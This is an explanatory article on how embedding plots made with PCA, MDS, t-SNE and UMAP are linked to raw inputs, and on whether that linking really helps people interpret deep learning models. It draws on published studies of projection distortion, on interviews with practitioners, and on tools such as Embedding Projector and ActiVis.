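# Linking embedding plots to raw data: how it works and whether it helps people understand deep learning models

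## Embeddings, projections and linked views

A deep learning model is a stack of mathematical layers that turns an input, such as a photograph or a series of sensor readings, into an output, such as a label or a forecast. Each layer produces a long list of numbers that people can't make much sense of by reading. Researchers therefore often collect the lists that a model computes for thousands of inputs, reduce each list to two coordinates and plot each input as a dot. Many tools then let the user select dots and look at the inputs behind them. People who build such tools often say that this last step makes the model easier to interpret, which is plausible and can be tested.

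### From an input to a dot

An *embedding* is the vector (the ordered list of numbers) that a model computes for one input, usually taken from an internal layer. The high-dimensional space of these vectors is the *embedding space*, or latent space. In practice, people use the term "embedding" more loosely. *VA + Embeddings STAR* (Huang, Witschard and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 122 visualization approaches that use embeddings and found no formally accepted definition. Its working definition is an alternative representation of data that aims to preserve the important relations between data points. The relation that matters is usually similarity. For example, *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) suggests that an engineer building song embeddings for a recommendation system might check that the nearest neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" but not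 "Let It Go".

Embeddings commonly contain several hundred numbers, too many to plot directly on a two-dimensional screen. A *projection* is a two- or three-dimensional layout of the embeddings, made by a method such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. Every method loses some information. For example, 101 points can all be the same distance from one another in 100 dimensions, but at most three can in two dimensions, so no flat plot of those 101 points can show all their distances correctly.

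In symbols, for inputs numbered $i = 1, \dots, n$:

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; z_i = f(x_i) \;\rightarrow\; y_i = P(z_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the raw input, $f$ is the part of the model up to the chosen layer, $z_i$ is the embedding, $P$ is the projection method and $y_i$ is the dot on the screen. (Writing $P(z_i)$ is a slight simplification. Methods such as t-SNE place all the points jointly, so the position of one dot depends on the whole collection.)

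A static scatter plot shows only the $y_i$, which give a reader little information on their own. *Visualizing Representations* (Olah, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a t-SNE plot of word embeddings that has lost its pop-up labels. The dots are in the same positions as before, but a reader can no longer find the cluster of male names, and Olah calls the plot "essentially useless". The axes of a t-SNE plot have no particular meaning, unlike those of an ordinary chart, where a dot's position shows values such as income or age.

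*Brushing* means selecting points in a plot, for instance by drawing a box or a lasso around them. *Linking* means showing that selection in another view. Heer and Shneiderman, in *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis*, define the pair as selecting elements in one display in order to highlight or hide the corresponding data in the others. The other view can be almost anything: Doerr, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Highlighting for Situated Brushing and Linking*, had people brush a scatter plot and then find the matching products on the shelves of a virtual supermarket. For embeddings, the view that matters most is the one that holds the raw inputs. The user draws a region $R$, and the program computes

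$$S = \{\, i : y_i \in R \,\}$$

and displays the inputs $x_i$ for every $i$ in $S$. It can also run the other way, from an input $x_j$ to its dot $y_j$.

### Six photographs

Suppose a toy model computes three numbers for each of six photographs, and suppose $P$ simply drops the third number.

| $i$ | Raw input $x_i$ | Embedding $z_i$ | Plotted point $y_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black dog on grass | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
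| 2 | brown dog on grass | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | car on grass | (1, 2, 6) | (1, 2) |
| 4 | white cat on a sofa | (7, 6, 0) | (7, 6) |
| 5 | grey cat on a sofa | (8, 6, 0) | (8, 6) |
| 6 | brown dog on a sofa | (7, 4, 0) | (7, 4) |

The plot has two visual clusters, one at the lower left and one at the upper right. A user draws a box around the lower left, from 0 to 3 on both axes. The program finds that points 1, 2 and 3 fall inside, fetches rows 1, 2 and 3, and shows two dogs and a car.

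That lookup is exact because the program uses the shared index $i$ to match each dot to its photograph. It does not estimate anything or invert $P$ or $f$, which would be impossible because the dot would be at (1, 2) whether the third number was 6 or 600. The lookup works equally well for good and terrible projections. The user can therefore be certain that these three photographs belong to these three dots, but everything else is open to error.

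The projection puts the car and the brown dog on grass at the same distance from the black dog, 1. In embedding space, the brown dog is still at distance 1, but the car is at $\sqrt{37}$, or about 6.1, and the white cat, which is in the other cluster, is at about 7.8. The model therefore represents the car as nearly as different from the black dog as the cat is, but the plot doesn't show this. A point like the car is usually called a false neighbour. The opposite error, a missing neighbour, occurs when a projection separates two points that are close in embedding space.

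The region the user selects also affects what the points seem to have in common. If the user stops the box at a height of 1.5, it leaves out the car and contains only the two dogs. The selection then suggests a group of dogs instead of a group of things on grass, and nothing in the data shows which box is right.

Users can draw the wrong conclusion even when the projection is faultless. With the smaller box, the user sees two dogs, both on grass, and cannot tell whether the model has grouped them by animal or by setting. Brushing the other cluster helps, because it reveals a dog among the cats. That dog is at distance 2 from the white cat and about 5.8 from the brown dog on grass, both in the plot and in embedding space. The model may therefore be attending to the setting, or to indoor lighting, which the three sofa photographs may share. The user has to decide which explanation is more likely,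 using the linked photographs as evidence.

### From brushed scatter plots to neural networks

Statisticians worked out most of this long before anyone applied it to deep learning. They had tables with $n$ records and $p$ numerical columns, equivalent to $n$ points in $p$ dimensions, and they also had to display them on flat screens. Brushing dates from the late 1970s. McDonald (1982), in *Interactive Graphics for Data Analysis*, described an early version on the Orion I, an experimental graphics workstation at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. It showed four variables in two side-by-side scatter plots. Points near the cursor turned red, those further away purple, and distant ones blue, and each point in the other plot took the colour of the point for the same record. An older design had joined matching points with lines. McDonald conceded that lines show single observations more precisely,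 but argued that analysts more often want to see how a whole region of one plot maps into the other. In 1987, *Dynamic Graphics for Data Analysis*, a review of interactive methods by Becker, Cleveland and Wilks, covered both linking and brushing.

*Painting multiple views of complex objects* (McDonald, Stuetzle and Buja, 1990) describes an early application very close to the modern use. It used a satellite image of the confluence of the muddy Rio Solimões and the dark Rio Negro, near Manaus in Brazil. Each pixel had a location and four measurements of light intensity. One window showed each pixel's location on the ground, and the other plotted two of the four intensities against each other. The authors wanted to know whether the water at the confluence was, spectrally, a simple mixture of the two rivers. As they swept the brush across the confluence in the first window, the highlighted points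 in the second moved along a straight line from the muddy-water pixels to the dark-water ones, as they would for a simple mixture.

The same paper describes a problem with matching points by their position in a list. In the standard program of the time, each plot kept its own list of coordinates and all plots shared one list of colours, so points were treated as the same if they had the same position in their lists. This fails when the lists differ. If an analyst opens one plot of all the patients in a clinical trial and another of only the male patients, row 17 is no longer the same person in both. McDonald and colleagues proposed giving each item an identity independent of its place in any list. The lookup in the toy example is exact only if each item's identity is tracked in this way.

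Linking is harder to use with embeddings than with the satellite data, where every dimension had a meaning and a second scatter plot could explain the first. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the individual coordinates of an embedding typically mean nothing by themselves, so a scatter plot of coordinate 12 against coordinate 80 would not help the user. The explanation has to come from the inputs. Olah had already published plots in which hovering over a dot revealed a word or the title of a Wikipedia article. The landmark tool was the Embedding Projector, which Google released as open-source software on 7 December 2016. It was available inside Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow and, as Smilkov (2016) announced in *Open sourcing the Embedding Projector*, as a web page that needed no installation. Anybody with a file of vectors and a file of labels could then make a linked plot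 within minutes.

### What "improves interpretability" can mean

If a user brushes a region, looks at the inputs and then says the model is easier to interpret, at least three different things may have happened.

Users of an embedding plot may learn about the dataset rather than the model. Olah's map of Wikipedia showed an unexpectedly huge cluster of sports articles, because individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles. Olah compares using a neural network this way to looking through a telescope, where one mostly learns about the stars.

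Or the user may have learned something about the model. The same essay plots the vectors that a translation network computed for English sentences just before it began to write French. Sentences that opened with the same word were close together, almost regardless of what followed. This surprised Olah, and it is a finding about the network because English sentences don't have to be grouped by first word. A reader also had to see the sentences to notice the pattern.

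The remaining possibility is that the user only feels better informed. Smilkov and colleagues held informal interviews with engineers and researchers at Google, and report that checking whether nearby points were related in meaning was an important step in "establishing trust in an algorithm". Such trust may be well founded, but users can feel just as well informed when they have drawn the wrong conclusion. For example, a user who brushes the lower left of the toy plot and sees three things on grass may conclude that the model has placed them close together, which is wrong about the car. A questionnaire that asks people whether a tool helped them therefore cannot show whether they understood the model correctly.

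An embedding plot can map the data well without showing how the model under study, $f$, represents it. This can happen when the plot shows $g(x_i)$, where $g$ is an off-the-shelf encoder, a ready-made network that turns inputs into vectors. Using $g$ is often convenient because the internal layers of $f$ are out of reach or hard to extract, but $f$ may group the inputs differently. Olah suggests computing the distance between every pair of inputs under each network and comparing the two tables of distances. If the tables match, the networks arrange the inputs identically, up to rotations and reflections. If they don't, a cluster in the plot of $g$ is not evidence of a cluster in $f$. A match can't be assumed, because even training the same network twice produces a new representation each time.

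### The claim and whether anyone tested it

*Decoding Latent Spaces* (Santamaria-Valenzuela, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) says that the interface of DeepVATS, a visual tool for long time series, lets users link points in regions of the embedding space with raw temporal behaviour, "enhancing the interpretability within the embedding space analysis". The journal version (2026) repeats this claim. Both versions make a stronger claim about a tool for sports and transport data that has no interactive connection between its scatter plot and the raw data, judging that combining its labelling functions with the interactivity of DeepVATS "would greatly add interpretability to the results".

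The wording does not mention that users of such a tool select regions of the projection, which do not necessarily correspond to regions of embedding space, as the car among the dogs shows. It also leaves unclear whether the gain in interpretability concerns the time series, the model or the user's confidence.

Neither version tests the claim. The link was available throughout, so there was no condition without it for comparison, and the authors interpreted the plots themselves. They studied whether a lower training loss makes the embedding space easier to interpret, and how much fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data) it takes to get clear clusters. They ran three sizes of MOMENT, a family of pretrained time-series models, with and without fine-tuning, on four synthetic series and one real one. They were fairly disappointed with the results, because fine-tuning cut the smallest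 model's loss by up to 22% but hardly changed the plots.

The choice of encoder can affect how readable an embedding plot is, and the encoder that reconstructs the data better can give the less readable plot. DeepVATS originally used a much smaller network than MOMENT, trained to fill in hidden stretches of a series. On a synthetic series with two planted anomalies, the authors found the anomalies harder to pick out with MOMENT than with the older network, even though MOMENT had a much lower reconstruction error in their comparison (a mean squared error of about 0.10, against 0.37).

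The paper also contains some incidental evidence for linking, though Santamaria-Valenzuela and colleagues do not present it that way. Another synthetic series consists of four known segments. The smallest MOMENT model produced a plot with five tangled clusters, which a reader might take for the four segments plus a little noise. When the researchers selected the clusters one at a time and looked at the matching stretches of the series, four of the five covered the entire series. The clusters therefore did not correspond to the segments, and the plot alone would not have revealed this. However, this is a single case, and the people reading the plot already knew where the segments were.

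## Choosing what to plot and how to project it

In the toy example, each of the six photographs came with three unexplained numbers. With a real network, someone has to choose which layer the numbers come from, whether each dot represents a whole input or part of one, and which projection method to use. These choices determine what a selected region can be evidence of, and linking the plot to the raw data afterwards can't undo them.

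### Layer, unit and pooling

A region of the plot is evidence about the layer that supplied the vectors. In an image classifier, early layers mostly encode edges, colours and textures, while later ones encode parts of objects and whole objects. Training pushes the last layer before the output to separate the classes, so users should expect visual clusters that match the labels there. These clusters mostly just confirm that training worked, and exceptions, such as a dog among the cats, are more informative. In an early layer, a region may contain only photographs with a lot of green. That doesn't mean the classifier relies on green to make its decisions, because later layers may discard the information.

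Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for each token at each layer. The first vector comes from a lookup table, so "bank" starts with the same vector in sentences about rivers and about loans, and the two uses can only separate in later layers. In a model that predicts the next token, the last layers tend to encode the next token more than the current one. Something similar may explain why Olah's translation network, which was about to produce its first French word, grouped English sentences by how they began.

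The next choice is what each dot represents. A typical vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and computes a vector for each. If each dot represents a whole photograph, a region contains photographs that are similar overall, whereas with one dot per patch, a region might contain only grass. Plotting patches could help show whether the model grouped the dogs in the toy plot by animal or by setting, because dog patches and grass patches get separate dots. However, 10,000 photographs would then produce 1.96 million dots. Each patch's vector also contains information from the rest of the photograph, so it's better to show the patch outlined in its photograph than cropped out.

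In a plot of tokens, each dot stands for one occurrence of a word in one context, so the user needs to see the surrounding sentence. In GPT-type models, only the text up to and including a token can affect its vector, so later text can't explain where the dot is. In a plot of whole documents, each dot may reflect only part of the text, because many text encoders read only the first 512 tokens or so. A user who reads the whole document may therefore explain its position by a passage that the model never received.

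The model's input can also contain more than the tool displays. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of projection methods, plots 485,859 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. The language model that computed the vectors received each paragraph with its article's title in front. Two paragraphs may therefore be close together partly because they share a title, and users would not see this in a tool that showed only the paragraphs.

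Plotting a whole photograph or document as one dot requires combining its many vectors into one, which is called pooling. The most common method is averaging. If half the patches of one photograph have the vector (4, 0) and half have (0, 4), while every patch of another has (2, 2), both photographs average to (2, 2) and share a dot, although they have no patch vector in common. Averaging also weights each part of an image by the area it fills. If a dog fills 20 of the 196 patches, about 90% of the average comes from the background, so a region of the plot containing such photographs may well reflect the setting rather than the dog. Taking the largest value of each coordinate instead (max pooling) lets a small object count for more, but loses how much of the image it filled. Many transformers also have a special summary token. If the model's output depends on that token alone, its vector at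 the last layer is the natural one to plot for a claim about the output.

Finally, most projection methods need a measure of distance. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) are 12.7 apart by ordinary (Euclidean) distance but 0 apart by cosine distance, which compares only directions. De Bodt and colleagues scaled every paragraph vector to length 1, which makes both measures give the same neighbours.

### PCA and MDS

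Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the flat view of the data that keeps the most variance. It subtracts the mean from every embedding, finds the direction in which the points vary most, and then finds the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variance. Each point's coordinates are its positions along these two directions:

$$y_i = W^\top (z_i - \bar z)$$

The columns of $W$ are the two eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The plot keeps a fraction $(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)/\sum_k \lambda_k$ of the variance.

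PCA would have separated the car from the dogs in the toy plot. The two principal components keep 98.7% of the variance of the six embeddings, whereas dropping the third number kept 73.4%. In the PCA plot, the car is 6.07 from the black dog, close to the true distance of 6.08, while the brown dog on grass is 0.80 from the black dog.

Because PCA is a perpendicular projection, it can shrink distances but never stretch them. Two dots far apart on the plot therefore stand for embeddings at least that far apart. Dots close together may still stand for embeddings that are far apart, as the car among the dogs showed. With real embeddings, the plot can leave out most of the variance. The first two components of the Wikipedia paragraphs hold only 6.6% of it.

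Multidimensional scaling (MDS), in its metric form, moves the dots until the distances between them match the distances in embedding space as closely as possible, for all pairs, near and far. MDS does poorly when all the distances are similar, as they are for the 101 equidistant points mentioned earlier and often are in high dimensions.

### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced a method that gives up on most distances and tries to keep neighbours together. It first turns the distances from each point $i$ into probabilities, called affinities:

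$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert z_i - z_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Close points get high affinities and distant points get almost none. The width $\sigma_i$ determines how far the neighbourhood of $i$ extends, and the program sets it separately for each point by means of the *perplexity*, which the user chooses. The perplexity of a set of affinities is

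$$2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

and works as an effective number of neighbours. If point $i$ spreads its affinity evenly over 30 others, the perplexity is exactly 30. The program adjusts $\sigma_i$ until every point reaches the chosen value, commonly between 5 and 50. A point in a crowded area gets a small $\sigma_i$ and a point in a sparse area gets a large one. This largely evens out the density of the data, so the size and tightness of a visual cluster in a t-SNE plot mean very little.

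Next, t-SNE makes the affinities symmetric, with $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, and defines affinities for the dots on the plot:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This function falls off more slowly with distance than the exponential does. Moderately distant points can therefore move further apart on the plot, which reduces crowding in the middle. Finally, the program moves the dots to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

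$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Neighbours that the plot has separated have a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$, so they add a lot to this sum. A pair with a tiny $p_{ij}$ adds almost nothing wherever its dots are, so the sum only weakly constrains how distant clusters are arranged. The minimisation usually starts with a phase called early exaggeration, which multiplies the $p_{ij}$ by a constant so that neighbours gather quickly. The minimisation ends at a local minimum, so different starting positions can give different plots.

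### UMAP

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced in *UMAP*, builds a network of neighbours and then draws it. For each point, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours (15 by default) and gives the link to neighbour $j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\max(0,\; d(z_i, z_j) - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and the program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights from each point add up to $\log_2 k$. If a link has weight $a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other, its combined weight is $a + b - ab$. The program then lays out the network by pulling linked points together in proportion to the weight of their link and pushing each point away from a random sample of others.

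Because the formula subtracts $\rho_i$, the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. Even an input unlike anything else in the dataset is therefore connected to its nearest neighbour at full strength. Adding the same amount to every distance also leaves the weights unchanged, and t-SNE has a similar property.

Two settings affect what a region looks like. A small $k$ brings out fine detail but tends to break the data into many small pieces, while a large $k$ emphasises the overall shape. The minimum distance controls how tightly dots can pack, so a dense cluster may be due more to this setting than to the model. UMAP's attraction is also stronger than t-SNE's, which makes its clusters more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, de Bodt and colleagues found that UMAP separated large topics more clearly, whereas t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries.

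### Which method suits which question

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers to find out how often researchers use these two methods for the wrong purpose. It sorts the uses into seven tasks and draws on earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit each task.

| Task | What the user wants to know | Better suited |
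|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Which points are most like this one? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Which points belong to no cluster? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Cluster identification | What groups are there? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance investigation | How different are these two points? | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability investigation | How distinct are the labelled classes? | PCA, MDS |
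| Cluster distance investigation | Which clusters are similar to each other? | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster density investigation | Which clusters are more varied inside? | PCA, MDS |

Drawing a lasso around a group of dots counts as cluster identification, so t-SNE and UMAP are reasonable choices for a linked plot. A t-SNE plot can suggest that a set of photographs forms a group, but comparing regions, for example to judge whether that group is more like the cats than the cars, requires a different method or a calculation on the embeddings themselves.

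Jeon and colleagues call their ratings coarse because settings such as perplexity also matter. The data matter too. De Bodt and colleagues scored each method on the Wikipedia paragraphs using two measures. The first was the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in embedding space that were still among its ten nearest on the plot. The second was the correlation between distances on the plot and distances in embedding space.

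| Method | Nearest neighbours kept | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| MDS | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| t-SNE | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| UMAP | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The neighbour scores agree with the ratings, but they are low. Of the ten dots nearest to a given dot, on average fewer than three are true nearest neighbours with t-SNE and fewer than one with UMAP. This is still far above chance, about 1 in 50,000. The rest may be only slightly further down the list of neighbours, but a user can't assume the closest dots are the most similar paragraphs. PCA preserved distances hardly better than t-SNE here, though it reached 0.92 on a dataset of mouse brain cells whose first two components held 49% of the variance. The advice to judge distances by PCA therefore depends on how much variance the plot keeps, which a tool can easily print beside the axes.

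Some data vary gradually and have no distinct clusters. De Bodt and colleagues also projected cells from lab-grown brain tissue, sampled over 120 days of development. PHATE, a method designed for gradual change, showed the cells along a continuous path. UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters instead. They could do the same to a model's embeddings that change gradually, for instance with the age of a face, and a user who brushed one of the clusters would be selecting an arbitrary section of a continuum.

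### True and false clusters

Mathematicians have shown that t-SNE finds clusters when they are clear enough. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that the early exaggeration phase recovers well-separated clusters. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proves that t-SNE keeps clusters visibly apart under a general condition that covers mixtures of well-separated bell-shaped distributions and many other kinds of data.

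According to these theorems, if the data has clusters, the plot will show them. Somebody who brushes a visual cluster needs the converse, that a cluster in the plot is also a cluster in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, shows that the converse is false. Its main argument takes only a little arithmetic.

Suppose a dataset has two clusters, and any two points are 1 apart if they are in the same cluster and 10 apart if they are in different ones. The clusters are very clear. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the squared distances from 1 and 100 to 10,001 and 10,100. The distances become about 100.0 and 100.5, which differ by only 0.5%, so every point is now almost equally far from every other.

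The t-SNE plot doesn't change. When a constant $C$ is added to every squared distance, each exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ becomes

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2 + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The last factor is the same in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. With $\sigma_i^2 = 50$, for example, a point in the same cluster has $e^{0.99} \approx 2.69$ times the affinity of a point in the other cluster, both before and after the change. The factor cancels for any $\sigma_i$, so a given perplexity also selects the same widths as before. Bergam and colleagues prove in general that the two datasets have exactly the same affinities, and therefore the same possible t-SNE plots, at any perplexity.

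One way to build such a dataset is to give each point its own extra dimension and move the point $\sqrt{C/2}$ along it, about 70.7 in the example. Any two points then differ in two extra dimensions, each of which adds $C/2$ to the squared distance between them.

Bergam and colleagues measure how clear clusters are with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to the rest of its cluster and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. In the example, the average score falls from 0.9 to about 0.005. They prove that any clustered dataset with a positive score has "impostors", which are datasets with the same t-SNE plot but scores as close to zero as one likes. They built an impostor from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original.

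An impostor keeps the ranking of distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours as in the original, but the plot misrepresents how much nearer they are. When a user brushes a tight, isolated cluster of photographs, the model may represent them as only very slightly more alike than any other selection.

The theorem applies to real models only to a limited extent, because an exact impostor of $n$ points needs $n - 1$ dimensions, and the Wikipedia embeddings have 768 dimensions for nearly half a million points. But pairwise distances among those paragraphs do tend to be similar, as de Bodt and colleagues note, and exaggeration matters most when distances are similar. Nearly equal distances also make t-SNE unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points at equal distances from one another, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got very different plots depending on the changes.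 They chose the changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

Plots can also miss clusters that exist. In the same paper, t-SNE correctly showed two well-separated groups in a set of 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, but merged them into a single blob when one point was added at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, the mean was closer to most points than they were to one another, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost all of them. PCA still showed two groups. With embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, it took 220 added points to halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot.

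The paper contradicts the table's ratings on outliers. The affinities $p_{j|i}$ of every point sum to 1, however distant the point is, so t-SNE draws even extreme outliers towards the other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that no finished t-SNE plot of a large dataset can show one point separated from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest (for plots at least one unit wide). In practice they seldom saw gaps above 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart. They conclude that t-SNE is unsuitable for detecting outliers.

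Jeon and colleagues base their opposite rating partly on a user study in which people found outliers most accurately with t-SNE and UMAP. The two results may concern different kinds of outlier. A point of doubtful membership between two clusters often remains visible in a t-SNE plot, but a point far from all the others may not. To find distant outliers, it is safer to use PCA or to list the embeddings with the largest distances to their nearest neighbours. UMAP does not solve this problem, since it often placed distant outliers deep inside clusters in the experiments of Bergam and colleagues. It was also unstable when distances were nearly equal, though adding a single point damaged its plots less than those of t-SNE.

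### Are the plots specious?

The fiercest argument about t-SNE and UMAP has been among biologists, who routinely use them to plot the gene activity of thousands of single cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that the plots distort the data so badly that they are counterproductive even for exploration.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, which means fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same. Worse, the plots could change the result of a comparison. Two methods for merging datasets of pancreatic cells mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but on the UMAP plots one merged dataset looked well mixed and the other didn't. They also note that common software uses the same network of neighbours to compute clusters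 and to draw the plot, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

Chari and Pachter trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange cells in any shape they chose while preserving some of the distances. Their best-known example, a plot shaped like an elephant, preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They argue from this that the shapes in UMAP plots are arbitrary.

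In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) repeated the elephant comparison and got the same numbers, but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and classes. When they predicted a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the plot, they were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time with the elephant or two-dimensional PCA. At least 15% of a cell's nearest neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP plots were also its nearest neighbours in the original data, compared with less than 5% for the elephant and PCA. The cell types had come from clustering, which might have favoured methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues also simulated a dataset with known types and reached the same conclusion.

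This answers the elephant argument well, but not the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper, which Lause and colleagues explicitly leave aside. The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the plots distort distances, and both advise against calculating anything from the two-dimensional coordinates. They disagree about exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, as long as researchers then test these on the high-dimensional data.

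They also found that the cell types were much better separated on the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data, as measured by the silhouette score. Bergam and colleagues would call this exaggeration. Lause and colleagues take it as a sign that the original distances are unreliable, so that preserving them may be undesirable. Either can be right, because independent noise in many dimensions adds a roughly constant amount to every squared distance. A method that ignores such a constant reveals real groups if the constant is noise, but makes weak groups look strong if it reflects real differences between the inputs. The plot is the same in both cases, so the user can't tell which it is. Brushing a region and looking at the inputs may show that they have something in common, but not how strongly the model separates them from everything else.

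### Other methods

Several newer methods try to keep more of what t-SNE and UMAP lose. According to Jeon and colleagues, densMAP modifies UMAP to show how crowded or sparse each cluster is, while PaCMAP and UMATO better preserve global structure, such as the distances between points. De Bodt and colleagues mention multiscale t-SNE, which combines neighbourhoods of different sizes to get a more meaningful overall layout. These methods are sensible choices if users are likely to compare regions, but they still have to fit hundreds of dimensions into two. Chari and Pachter found that the elephant-shaped embedding scored about as well as densMAP.

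Supervised versions need more care because they use the class labels to find a layout that separates the classes. The separation on the plot therefore comes partly from the method and is poor evidence that the model separates the classes.

The choice of method also affects how a user can add an input that wasn't in the original collection. With PCA, the program applies the same formula to the new embedding. Standard t-SNE has no such formula because it places all the points jointly, although some variants train a neural network to compute positions. UMAP software can place new points on an existing map, but their positions may reflect the map more than the points themselves. When Chari and Pachter placed uniformly distributed random points on a map made from single-cell data, the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

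## Designing the link between points and inputs

Most tools offer several ways to get from a plot to the data, such as drawing a lasso and looking at the photographs inside it. Three tools besides the Embedding Projector show the range. *ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) presents a system for inspecting Facebook's own models, built at the company through design sessions with more than 15 of its engineers and researchers. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) describes a viewer that works like an online street map. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Apple's open-source tool of the same name, the newest of the three. Together, these tools and some research prototypes use eight kinds of link.

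| Link | What the user provides | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or click | a dot $y_i$ | its input $x_i$ |
| Thumbnails | nothing | every input, drawn at its position |
| Lasso or box | a region $R$ | the inputs of all dots in $R$ |
| Shared filter | a condition, such as a country or a date | the dots and table rows that meet it |
| Nearest neighbours | a dot $y_i$ | the inputs whose embeddings are closest to $z_i$ |
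| Reverse link | an input $x_j$ | its dot $y_j$ |
| Region label | nothing | a few words or examples for each area |
| Inverse projection | any position on the plot | a newly generated input |

Only the nearest-neighbour link depends on distances in embedding space. Lassos, region labels and inverse projections use positions on the plot, so distortions in the plot affect them. The other links are exact lookups regardless of the projection.

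### What practitioners say about projections

Two research groups interviewed embedding users before building their tools. For *Emblaze*, Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) spoke to nine experts in fields such as language, computer vision and computational biology. All nine had used methods like t-SNE and UMAP, and several distrusted them. Two worried about false clusters, and another pointed out that a badly clustered plot doesn't necessarily mean a bad model. A signal processing researcher said of t-SNE that "it's hard for me to pose different questions to it". The clusters make sense if a model has already learned what its builder wanted, but then they only confirm what the builder knew. Otherwise the clusters are mixed, and the builder can't tell from the plot what the model grouped the points by. Many of the nine avoided projection-based tools altogether, though they found the plots useful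 for a first impression and for presenting results.

Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022), in *Embedding Comparator*, interviewed 13 users and heard similar doubts. One had given up t-SNE because "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE". Nine of the 13 used projections and 11 looked up the nearest neighbours of particular items, a routine that one team called "global check and local check". Six users said they chose items for the local check ad hoc, and some feared that other researchers would accuse them of cherry-picking.

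Both groups responded by keeping the plot for navigation and computing neighbours in embedding space. Boggust and colleagues also made PCA the default projection because it produces the same plot every time. The interviews are a guide to what users want, which may differ from what helps them. The samples were also small, and Boggust and colleagues recruited seven of their 13 users through their own professional network.

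### Hovering, clicking and thumbnails

Hovering is the easiest link to build and the quickest to use. In WizMap, for example, a user can hover over a dot to read the abstract of a research paper. Kahng and colleagues show how this can help with an imaginary user, Susan, who has trained a network to sort questions by the kind of answer they need. She hovers over questions with numerical answers that the network has misclassified as requests for a description. Many begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", and so do most requests for a description. After reading only a few short sentences, Susan suspects that the network relies too much on the opening words.

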